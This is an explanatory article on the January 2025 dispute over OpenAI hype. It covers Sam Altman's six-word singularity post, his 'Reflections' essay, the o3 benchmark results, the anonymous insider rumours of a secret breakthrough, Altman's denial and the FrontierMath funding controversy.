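# Sam Altman's "near the singularity" post and the January 2025 dispute over OpenAI hype

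## What Altman and OpenAI staff said in early January 2025

On Saturday, 4 January 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wrote on X that he had always wanted to write a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." It was his first post of the year, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025). An OpenAI researcher had joked about superintelligence on X the day before, and on Sunday, 5 January, Altman wrote in an essay that the company knew how to build human-level AI. Some readers concluded from these remarks that OpenAI had already built such a system in secret, which Altman denied on 20 January.

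People in the field use several terms in this dispute loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI defines it somewhat more strictly, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," a definition Time quoted in its coverage of Altman's essay. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in a 2014 book that Altman has praised. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses humans and progress becomes too fast to predict.

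Takeoff is the period in which AI improves rapidly, partly by speeding up its own development. In theory, an AI that could do AI research would help build a better successor, which would do the research faster still. People disagree about whether this would happen slowly or fast (Fortune, 2025). The question became more topical in late 2024 because of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024.

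### Altman's two readings of the post

A few minutes after posting the six-word story, Altman wrote that it was supposed to be about either "the simulation hypothesis" or "the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens."

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that humans live inside a computer simulation. Altman did not spell out its connection with the singularity, but it is easy to reconstruct. Simulating a whole populated world would take technology far beyond today's, which a civilisation might have after its own singularity. If people now are living in such a simulation, the singularity has already happened in the world outside, and its apparent approach here is a kind of replay. Otherwise, it still lies ahead. On this reading, "which side" means whether this is the original history or a copy, and the answer does not depend on what OpenAI had in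 its laboratories.

In the takeoff reading, AI systems gradually take over more of the work of AI research, and each generation arrives a little sooner than the last. At some point the process no longer depends much on human researchers, and "which side" means before or after that point. Nothing marks the moment clearly, so the people living through it could identify it only afterwards, if at all. OpenAI's models would presumably be among those driving a takeoff, so a reader could take the post as a remark about the company. But Altman named no model, ability or date. Taken literally, his explanation even counts against a secret breakthrough, since someone who had watched a system in the lab begin to improve itself would have a fairly good idea of which side he was on.

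On the takeoff reading, the word "near" meant that Altman thought the critical moment was close, whether just ahead or just behind. That is a serious belief for the head of a leading AI company, but it is about the whole field, and he offered no evidence for it. He also wrote that he liked that the story "works in a lot of other ways too", which left readers free to supply their own meaning. Altman did eventually say which side of the singularity he thought we were on. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

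### The o3 demonstration

Readers who took the post as a hint had a recent reason to. On 20 December 2024, about two weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented o3, the successor to o1, and published test scores that surprised many people who follow the field.

Mathematicians paid most attention to o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished, research-style mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25%, a result many people had thought was at least a year away. Critics were soon attacking OpenAI over the benchmark, as Meyer (2025) reported on 21 January in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

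On ARC-AGI, a contest of grid puzzles meant to resist preparation, o3 scored 87.5%. Altman later described 85% as the contest's pass mark and said that o3 had passed "with no custom work, just out of the box." However, OpenAI had trained o3 on about 300 of the contest's public practice puzzles, which is legitimate but is still preparation. The run that reached 87.5% also used far more computing power than the contest's rules allowed. Passing the contest did not amount to AGI either, although PYMNTS wrote in a headline that the new model "Passes AGI Threshold."

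OpenAI also reported that o3 scored 87.7% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 78% for o1, and 71.7% on a test of real software repairs. Its estimated rating in competitive programming was above 2,700, which put it among the best human competitors.

The timing probably mattered as much as the numbers. OpenAI presented o3 only about a hundred days after previewing o1, and a reader who expected that pace to continue could imagine that the company was already running a still better model internally. Almost nobody outside could check, because OpenAI had only just opened o3 to outside safety testers and the public could not use it. Altman had also raised expectations in November, when the investor Garry Tan asked him in an interview what he was excited about in 2025. "AGI," he replied. "I'm excited for that."

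### The other statements, 3 to 5 January

Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had posted on Friday, 3 January, about missing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence." VentureBeat (2025) reported the line alongside Altman's essay. The tone is wry, but the wording implies that "we" now know how. McAleer did not say whether "we" meant OpenAI or the whole field, and described no method. The Decoder (2025) took the post to suggest that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. If so, McAleer was claiming more than Altman did two days later.

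On Sunday, 5 January, Altman (2025) looked back in *Reflections* on the two years since the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the essay is memoir, covering the chatbot's unexpected success, the board's decision to fire him in November 2023, his return, and growth from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. The passage that people quoted is only a few sentences near the end. In it, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." He believed that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a material difference to what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction.) He added that the company was starting to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word," and conceded that this sounded like science fiction.

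Altman was more cautious in the essay's opening, where he wrote that there was "still so much we don't know, and it's still so early." Few people quoted that part. In *OpenAI #10*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the later passage as a plain statement of plans, with AI workers arriving that year, AGI not long after and superintelligence soon after that. That order is a fair reading, but Mowshowitz inferred the intervals, since Altman gave a date only for the AI workers.

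Bloomberg published a long interview with Altman on the same Sunday. At the end of the essay, Altman thanked the interviewer, Josh Tyrangiel, for "sort of prompting" it. In the interview he did give a timeframe for AGI, saying that it "will probably get developed during this president's term," meaning Donald Trump's term, which was to run from 20 January 2025 to January 2029. VentureBeat wrote that the interview took place before OpenAI announced o3. Yet Altman cites o3's ARC-AGI score in it, so either he was quoting a result that was not yet public or Bloomberg added that passage later.

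Altman was less sure what he was forecasting. He told Tyrangiel that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that he preferred OpenAI's five-level scale for tracking its progress, though he granted that each level had people who would call it AGI. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, highlighted the rough test he offered instead, which was that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if a company could hire it as a remote employee and get a great software engineer. A month earlier, Altman had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with a long period between AGI and superintelligence. On that view, saying that AGI is close does not necessarily mean that the world is about to change beyond recognition.

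Altman told Bloomberg that he expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and that the only way to deal with the risks was "to ship product and learn." Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, sounded graver on X that day. "The world isn't grappling enough with the seriousness of AI," he wrote. In a long thread, he said AI would disturb domestic and international politics, the efficiency of markets, the pace of technological change, and people's social ties and emotional dependence on one another. He said businesses, institutions and countries would have to change their strategies.

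### How much outsiders could check

Nobody in these posts and interviews said OpenAI had built AGI or superintelligence. Some of the statements were much more useful to outsiders than others.

The six-word story was a joke that made no testable claim. McAleer's post was also a joke, but it implied a claim to know a method, and Altman made the corresponding claim about AGI outright. Such claims are hard for outsiders to assess. OpenAI could show that it was right only by building the system, and failing to do so within a year or two would not show that it was wrong, because a company can know (or sincerely think it knows) what to do and still need years of work and a great deal of money to do it. Nor does the claim imply that OpenAI had a secret. Someone who believed that scaling up the training behind o1 and o3 would be enough could have made the same claim based on results that OpenAI had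 already published.

The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" is also ambiguous. It presumably refers to OpenAI's published definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, a much higher bar than matching one very good remote software engineer. But there was also a financial definition. Time, citing a report in The Information, wrote that an unpublished agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, tied AGI to a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once the company reached AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when that was.

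The sentence about agents is the easiest to check because it gives a year, but it is still a soft prediction. Altman wrote "may", spoke only of the "first" agents, put "join the workforce" in quotation marks and did not say how large a change in output would count as material. A subheading in VentureBeat's article replaced his "may" with "will". The forecast of AGI within Trump's term has a clear deadline, but it depends on how AGI is defined, and "probably" allows for a miss. It was also fairly ordinary for the head of an AI company, and Altman could have made it without having seen anything hidden from the public. Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said that AI might outsmart humans by 2026, Time noted, while a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers had put the chance of AI outperforming humans at most tasks by 2027 at 10%.

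Achiam's thread was a general warning, and he did not mention a date or a particular system. An employee who had seen a secret breakthrough might have written it, but so might anyone who took the o3 scores seriously.

### The "few thousand days"

At least one press report credited Altman's January essay, "Reflections", with a prediction that is not in it. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, wrote that the essay had raised the possibility of "superintelligence in a few thousand days." Altman (2024) had used that phrase in *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, and Morris (2024) covered it for Fortune the next day in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Time correctly attributed the words to Altman's previous writing.

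The original sentence was also more guarded than the phrase suggests. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quoted it in full. Altman called the timetable "possible" and added that "it may take longer", though he was confident of getting there. Attributing the sentence to the January essay gives that essay a date for superintelligence that Altman did not include. The closest he came there was "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see." The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI already had a superintelligence in January 2025, since two thousand days from September 2024 runs to March 2030 and three thousand to December 2032.

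## The rumour of a secret breakthrough and Altman's denial

Nobody at OpenAI had said in early January that the company had built AGI, but other people made that claim over the next two weeks. Around the middle of the month, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, offered a theory of why OpenAI's staff sounded cheerful. Anonymous accounts on X that posted as if they were company insiders claimed that a new model had frightened its makers. On 19 January the news site Axios reported that a breakthrough was coming within weeks, "possibly" from OpenAI. Altman responded the next day.

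### Gwern's comment

Gwern was replying to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong about models that give better answers when they spend more computing power on each question. The post suggested that o1 and o3 had brought AGI closer by a year at most. Gwern objected that it left out the main use of a model like o1, which was to make training data for its successor.

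Gwern guessed that OpenAI was training each model on the successes of the one before it, though the company had not published how it trained o3. If o1 works on a hard mathematics problem with a known answer, most of its attempts may fail before one session reaches that answer. OpenAI can then cut the dead ends out of that session and train the next model on the short solution that remains. The next model needs much less searching to solve such problems, so it can work on harder ones, and its successes become training data in turn. Gwern compared the process to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose rating kept rising with training.

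If the guess was right, OpenAI had a reason to keep its best models private and sell smaller, cheaper ones trained on their output. Gwern wrote, "Outsiders may never see the intermediate models." This idea probably helped the rumour spread, because anyone who accepted it could no longer treat the lack of a public superhuman model as evidence that none existed.

Gwern suggested that watching the improvement from GPT-4o, the model beneath o1, to o3 "and wherever it is now!" might be why OpenAI staff were "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter." He added that there "may be a sense" that they had "broken out" into takeoff, with o4 or o5 able to automate the rest of AI research. He illustrated the change in tone with two public statements by Altman, one from November 2024 and a later one from "Reflections".

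The words "may be a sense" limit the claim to what OpenAI's employees might feel, but people repeating it soon dropped them. Nolan wrote in Fortune that Gwern had "claimed that OpenAI was on the edge of a breakthrough" and had theorised that the company "may have" broken out. People sharing the comment on X made the same change. The comment was easy to misread, though, because Gwern had added, without a "may", that the Chinese company DeepSeek could chase OpenAI's "tail lights", and the version that first circulated had no disclaimer.

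He later added a note, citing "the absurd response to this comment." He wrote that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI, "and I don't think they are about to achieve it either." He said he was only trying to work out what they thought, and that the training method behind o1 might even be a trick that raised benchmark scores once and then stopped producing gains.

In a follow-up, he explained his doubts. The loop needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can test code or check a final number. Most work has no such check, and being very good at coding does not make a model good at booking plane tickets. "It doesn't look like a break-out to me," he wrote. He could not see what justified OpenAI's confidence, but he left open whether the company was wrong or knew something he didn't.

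### Whom Gwern meant

Gwern also added a list of the people he had in mind, a more mixed group than his original word, "OAers", suggests.

Three of the seven people Gwern named worked at OpenAI in January 2025. They were Altman, Noam Brown, who researched its reasoning models, and "roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI researcher whom *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes as an "extremely-unofficial company representative." Two others had left in 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, in May and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, in October. By the end of that year Sutskever was running a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in a passage quoted in jsr6720's *AI Hype machine*. Will Bryk ran a search startup, Exa, and "Apples" was an anonymous account known for posting supposed leaks. Gwern also mentioned "personal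 communications", which nobody else can check.

Sutskever left before OpenAI had released o1, and Brundage before it announced o3, so their optimism, even if well founded, was poor evidence of what the company had in its laboratories in January. Gwern explicitly excluded three other accounts, "idontexist_nn", "RileyRalmuto" and "iruletheworldmo", which seem to be the ones that were by then telling the most dramatic stories.

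### The accounts that posed as insiders

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, pieced together the order of events soon afterwards.

1. Some accounts with a claimed but unproven link to OpenAI were excited about developments inside the company, and Gwern posted his comment to explain the excitement.
2. Several supposed insiders began to imply that a model had just finished training, that its abilities had surprised and scared researchers, and that it had to do with "Innovators", the fourth of OpenAI's five levels on the way to AGI. Gwern's comment went viral on X.
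3. News came out of GPT-4b micro, a specialised OpenAI model that suggests changes to the proteins used to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Two redesigned proteins were more than 50 times as effective, at least on preliminary measures.
4. The accounts started to say that the secret breakthrough was also in "health and longevity", but much broader.
5. Brown complained about hype, and Axios published its article. Meanwhile the accounts were raising the stakes, with superintelligence now "weeks, not years" away and a model called "o4-alpha" that OpenAI would hold back until 2026.
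6. Altman posted his denial, and the accounts deflated.

The fourth step does the most damage to the accounts' credibility. A real insider would have known the breakthrough's field before the newspapers did. As far as Ruthenis could tell, the accounts mentioned health only after the GPT-4b micro story was out, and their earlier hints amounted to little more than "innovators are coming." GPT-4b micro also matched the rumour poorly, because it was a research tool that did not do research on its own. Scientists chose the problem, trained the model on protein data and steered it with examples.

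The accounts also had weak credentials, and none offered any proof. One, "Satoshi", claimed to be blackmailing senior people at OpenAI into letting it post classified information. Another, "Riley Coyote", had a different backstory but suggested that "Satoshi" was its source, so a story that appeared on both accounts still had only one source. A third, which Ruthenis calls "the strawberry guy" (Strawberry was a codename for o1), had been posing as an insider for about a year.

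Even so, they drew in careful readers. When the GPT-4b micro news broke, Ruthenis searched one account's posts for clues to a second biology result, and later struck out the whole exercise as "substance-less trolling." Ruthenis also considered whether OpenAI had orchestrated the affair, but didn't reach a conclusion.

Ruthenis argued that if something real had happened, employees would have been discussing it under their own names. The only one Ruthenis found doing so was Brown, who was playing the story down. Ruthenis seems to be right that no named employee spread the story of the frightening new model. Gwern did not attribute it to anyone on his list, and the press reports don't name any employee who told it.

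The supposed facts in the rumour came from accounts that nobody could identify, but named OpenAI employees helped create the mood in which people believed it. McAleer used his own name on 3 January when he joked about the days before "we" knew how to create superintelligence, and Altman signed "Reflections". Brown is on Gwern's list, and Gwern recalled him commenting that OpenAI had unpublished breakthroughs that would impress Gwern if he knew of them. Nolan traced the rumour partly to fans who took employees' teasers as a sign that OpenAI had reached AGI.

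### Noam Brown's post

Brown was well placed to know how advanced the reasoning models were. Before joining OpenAI, he had built programs that beat people at poker and the board game Diplomacy, and his finding that a program plays better when it has longer to think led to o1. On Friday, 17 January, he complained on X of "lots of vague AI hype on social media these days." He wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain." He thought o1 offered a new way to improve models by scaling them up, that OpenAI was still early in doing this, and that the company had "not yet achieved superintelligence."

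The Decoder read Brown's post as a direct challenge to statements from within OpenAI and contrasted it with McAleer's. The two posts are compatible, but they leave very different impressions of how much work remained. Brown ruled out superintelligence but apparently not AGI, so his post left open the possibility of a secret AGI, which Altman denied on Monday.

### The Axios article and the Washington briefing

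Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) brought the rumour to the mainstream press on 19 January. It reported that people building the leading models were "abuzz" that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce a breakthrough that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents to do complex human tasks." Axios described these as AI tools that pursue a goal and deliver a finished product. Given a single request, for example, one could design, test and deliver new payment software.

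Axios's sources for the breakthrough were unnamed people in the US government and at leading AI companies, who said that progress had recently exceeded projections. Axios also reported that several OpenAI employees had told friends the latest advances left them "jazzed and spooked". That account is secondhand, and the employees could easily have been reacting to o3. The people Axios quoted by name were talking about something else. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, had predicted that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could do the work of a mid-level engineer.

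The article had more caveats than its reputation suggests. Axios warned that the AI world "is full of hype", that investors gain from presenting small advances as epic ones, and that most people still struggled to get the popular models to do human work. It also said that agents would flop unless companies could persuade customers that the agents were reliable. Axios quoted Brown's complaint about vague hype but left out the part most relevant to the rumour, his statement that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence.

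Right after its opening claim, Axios wrote that it had learned Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US government officials in Washington on 30 January. It did not say that he would show them super-agents, but the order of the two claims suggested it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025) qualified the connection with "possibly". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents"* omitted that qualifier and said the presentation would reportedly feature them. Ruthenis, who was trying to debunk the story, remembered Axios as implying that Altman would brief Trump, but Axios had mentioned only officials.

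OpenAI (2025) had publicly announced the meeting on 13 January, when it published its Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals for the United States. Altman would host an event in Washington on 30 January to "preview the state of AI advancement" and discuss what it could do for the economy. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines proposals to bolster national security, drive economic growth* reported the plan the same day. Axios mentioned the Blueprint in its article, but not that the Blueprint contained the date. Its descriptions of the meeting as "closed-door" and of the audience as government officials were new. OpenAI had presented the event as the launch of a campaign to take AI's economic benefits to states across the country.

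Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #100*, did not accept the briefing as evidence of unknown advances. He reasoned that the government should be getting a briefing anyway, because a new administration and Congress were arriving just as OpenAI prepared to release o3. He was content to wait and see about the super-agents.

Ruthenis was also right that Axios was a partner of OpenAI. Axios (2025) had announced the deal on 15 January, four days before the article. Over three years OpenAI would pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, ChatGPT would use Axios journalism in its answers, and Axios could build its own tools with OpenAI's technology. It was OpenAI's first deal with a publisher to include funding for newsrooms. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive and a co-writer of the "Behind the Curtain" column, called the sum "significant" but told Nieman Lab (*OpenAI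 will fund four Axios Local newsrooms*, 2025) that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI."

The super-agents article does not mention the deal. That seems to be usual at Axios, which leaves the partnership out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story is about media deals, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal*. Axios should have told its readers. But the partnership doesn't establish Ruthenis's claim that the story was "surely coordinated with OpenAI". Reporters who had talked to excited staff and read the Blueprint could have written the same article without help from OpenAI's press office.

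### What Altman denied

Altman began his three-sentence post of Monday, 20 January, by blaming the platform: "twitter hype is out of control again." Chubby, an enthusiastic AI account on X, took this as "a blatant insult." Chubby's reply, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in *AI #101*, listed Altman's own contributions to the hype, including cryptic photographs of strawberries before the release of o1, the "few thousand days" and the six-word story (which Chubby remembered as a haiku). "The hype is by no means coming from the community," Chubby wrote. Mowshowitz did not much object to Altman's post, but thought the need for it reflected the problem Chubby described.

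The denial is in the second sentence and has two parts. Altman first responds to the talk of an announcement within weeks by saying "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month", a narrow promise that covers only February. The second part, "Nor have we built it", is much stronger. Altman had called AGI "a very sloppy term" two weeks earlier, so in principle he could have been relying on a demanding definition, but it is hard to think of one that the rumoured system would fail to meet, since it was said to be so capable that it scared its makers and put superintelligence weeks away. Although he did not mention superintelligence, his denial covers it too, because any superintelligence would count as AGI.

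Altman did not deny that OpenAI had unreleased models better than o3, or that some result had surprised its researchers. Both would be normal at a company that had just announced one model and was working on the next. His last sentence even encouraged a modest version of the rumour by promising "some very cool stuff" before asking readers to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!" He did not say what the cool stuff was, although OpenAI had products due within weeks. The "100x" was a figure of speech, and readers could not tell from it which expectations were reasonable.

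Altman also did not take back anything in "Reflections", including the claim to know how to build AGI and the forecast about agents in 2025. He had never written in the essay that OpenAI had already built AGI, so denying the rumour did not contradict it.

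## Sincere belief or managed expectations

Altman's denial ended the rumour but did not explain why OpenAI's staff had talked the way they did. Their motives are harder to settle, because the staff know what they believed but are themselves under suspicion. Commentators offered four explanations, more or less explicitly.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Staff reported what they believed | They make similar claims over many years, correct rumours that go beyond their beliefs, and sometimes act on those beliefs at a cost to themselves |
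| Staff were joking among themselves | The remarks are wry and contain little information, and the authors are surprised when strangers take them seriously |
| The company raised expectations for commercial or political gain | Bold claims cluster around funding rounds, launches and political openings, and the company presents its results in the best light |
| The company used deniable messaging on purpose | Staff choose vague wording where plain wording would do, coordinate it, and correct misreadings only when that suits them |

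The first three explanations can all be true at once. An OpenAI researcher could believe that AGI was close, joke about it with colleagues on X, and know that the joke didn't hurt the company's valuation. Deniable messaging also requires that someone wanted supporters to hear a promise and wanted to be able to disown it. Joking can explain the six-word story and McAleer's post, but not "Reflections", a signed essay that Altman evidently meant seriously.

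### Did Altman contradict himself?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, wrote on 20 January that Altman's claim to know how to build AGI "gave me Elizabeth Holmes vibes", and added, "Today he walked it back." Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos, and a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding its investors.

The second charge fails because Altman had claimed only to know how to build AGI, so he had nothing to walk back. The comparison with Holmes is also loose, since she misrepresented a product already in use, while Altman was describing a plan. The comparison works better as a complaint about asking people to trust claims they cannot check.

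Marcus also made a technical case in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, arguing that language models still failed on problems that differed slightly from their training data. In one test, o1 did 30% worse on university-level competition problems after researchers made minor changes, such as renaming the variables. Models also still made up facts and made common-sense errors. Marcus saw no principled solution to any of this, though he granted that he was not "absolutely 100% certain". If Marcus was right, Altman was overconfident but not necessarily insincere.

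David Meyer of Fortune had a better complaint, which does not depend on Altman having contradicted himself. He wrote that if Altman was so opposed to hype, he might want to take himself aside over the six-word story, which "came across as a strong hint." Someone who says nothing false can still be partly responsible for a false impression that he could have foreseen. The impression had formed by 6 January, when a contributor to X's Community Notes pointed out that Altman had written nothing about releasing AGI in 2025, in a draft preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025). Altman could have said so himself at any time in the next two weeks, but he waited until the rumour had reached Axios. In his defence, anonymous accounts had supplied most of the false detail, and no chief executive can answer every misreading.

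Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter attacking the AI industry, had made up his mind about Altman well before January. In *Silicon Valley's False Prophet*, he called Altman a "seedy grifter" who manipulates Silicon Valley's elite to hide a lack of technical and business ability. Zitron kept mocking him in 2025, in newsletters that Bored Reading excerpts. Someone who accepts this argument about Altman's character will read almost any of his posts as manipulation, so the January posts add little to the argument. Zitron's forecasts are also a reason for caution. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu found that Zitron had described Meta in November 2024 as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% the following year, to $201 billion.

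Other critics doubted the whole idea of AGI. In the podcast episode *Sam Altman's Fever Dream*, Bender and Hanna (2025) treated "Reflections" as a "fantasy story" and asked who would get the abundance it promised. In March, Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers saw AI leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin. People's views on the technology probably affect whether they think such claims are sincere, since someone who thinks AGI is remote will find it hard to believe that a well-informed person could honestly call it close.

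### What OpenAI stood to gain

Marcus answered "Reflections" with a parody in which OpenAI is "here for the glorious next rounds of funding" (reproduced in Kowatek's *Sam Altman says “we are now confident we know how to build AGI”*). OpenAI did have a financial motive, because it needed enormous sums for computing power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the promise of AGI as central to AI companies' pitch to investors. A 2024 New York magazine article, mirrored on Moviedown, had already argued that OpenAI benefited materially from its mix of bold claims, secrecy about products and cryptic posts by employees.

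OpenAI also had bad news to counter. Nolan noted recent reports that progress in improving models had stalled at the leading companies, including OpenAI. Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (April 2026) that when Altman is in trouble, he often tries to change the narrative with hype. That explanation fits January 2025, but it would also fit most other months, because a company of OpenAI's size and ambition is nearly always in some kind of trouble.

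OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, was also planning to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company, which would make it easier to raise money. Talk of imminent AGI might attract investors to the new company, but it could also backfire, because the closer OpenAI was to AGI, the stronger the case for keeping the nonprofit firmly in charge.

The change of government also gave Altman a political motive. He had donated $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration. When two Democratic senators accused him of trying to "cozy up" to the new administration, he replied that the contribution was personal. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange. Ruthenis thought Altman urgently needed Trump's goodwill because Elon Musk, his rival and a Trump adviser, wanted OpenAI crushed, and because the for-profit plan left the company legally exposed.

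On 21 January, the day after Altman's denial, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment fund MGX were to provide the initial funding. Musk said that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion, which would be hard to reconcile with the partners' promise to deploy $100 billion immediately. Altman said Musk was wrong. Ruthenis also cited an investment manager who thought the four backers might manage about $50 billion over four years. Later in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was aiming for one small data centre by the end of the year, and Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) credited Zitron with rightly doubting it.

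Stargate suggests that OpenAI was willing to announce very large figures before the money was in place. The timing of the denial is less informative. A company trying to maximize expectations would hardly have told its fans to cut theirs a hundredfold the day before its biggest announcement. But OpenAI was also about to release an agent called Operator, which would have disappointed people expecting AGI, so it had a reason to lower expectations.

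These motives can't show that Altman was insincere, because he would have had all of them even if he believed every word. Someone who really expects to build AGI has even more reason to raise money and court presidents, since he thinks more is at stake. But his words deserve less weight as evidence, because with these motives he might have said the same thing without believing it. Marcus came close to this point in 2026 when he wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that outlandish claims are "practically in the job description" of a modern chief executive. If so, one can infer little from such claims about what the executive thinks.

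Motives can also shape beliefs. People who have staked their careers on AGI probably find the evidence for it more persuasive than others do. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches" but acknowledged that he might mean them.

### The FrontierMath funding dispute

The best evidence that OpenAI managed expectations comes from the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI had paid for it, but the public did not learn this until 20 December 2024, the day the company announced o3's score of about 25%. The dispute began in January, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

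Epoch AI then wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would hold back to test models independently.

However, those 50 problems did not exist as a separate set when OpenAI announced its score. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, told Mowshowitz that OpenAI had received about 200 problems in early December, and that Epoch AI was still finishing the last 100, from which it would choose the 50. OpenAI had therefore run the test itself, on problems whose answers it held. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" without its own test.

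OpenAI and Epoch AI share the blame for the secrecy. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before launching the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that many of them did not know.

The more serious suspicion was that OpenAI had used the problems to improve o3. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them. Critics replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by testing several versions of a model and keeping the best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done either. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at the results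 only after choosing which version to announce. Mowshowitz thought this settled the matter for o3, though he had heard that many mathematicians still felt OpenAI had cheated. The problems were delivered in early December, which fits McAleese's account, but outsiders have no evidence for the rest of it beyond his statement.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the released o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, published on 18 April 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, pointed out that this did not mean OpenAI had lied. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that the company's score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 had used a great deal of computing power on each question. OpenAI had also published a lower figure. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of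 OpenAI explained that the company had since tuned the model to be cheaper and more useful. Epoch AI had also updated the set of problems.

The 25% score was probably real, but it was a best case that people using the released model could not expect to match. It still had a large effect. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was written by a European AI Office employee who was "really freaked out" by the announcement and asked Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, about it the next day. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The writer later decided that both of them had read too much into the score. If Glazer could overreact, it is not surprising that people on X did too.

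Marcus told Fortune that the o3 presentation was "manipulative and disgraceful" and that OpenAI had deliberately structured it to make o3 seem closer to AGI than it was. It is well documented that the presentation was selective, but the evidence that OpenAI intended to mislead is much weaker.

### The case for deliberate deniability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, suggested that OpenAI might gain from putting "hidden complications and gotchas" into its research reports. He reasoned that supporters can believe the results while sceptics dismiss them, and "OpenAI benefits from both." He was talking about FrontierMath, but the same reasoning applies to vague posts. Fans can read the six-word story as a hint of a breakthrough and sceptics can read it as a joke, so Altman never has to defend a claim.

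Ruthenis applied a similar argument, also credited to Yudkowsky, to the January rumour. Repeated false alarms keep supporters excited and train everyone else to ignore alarming claims. If a real whistleblower later posted anonymously about a dangerous breakthrough, nobody would listen. This would be a serious harm even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

Even if the hype helped OpenAI, that does not prove OpenAI planned it, and the benefit may not last. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the FrontierMath affair, thought that OpenAI had gained a little extra publicity when it announced o3 but looked worse afterwards, "at least for those paying attention". He now saw little reason to trust its communications, including posts by its employees. Such a tactic fools followers who check only once, but many do not check and new followers keep arriving, so it could still work on a large, inattentive audience.

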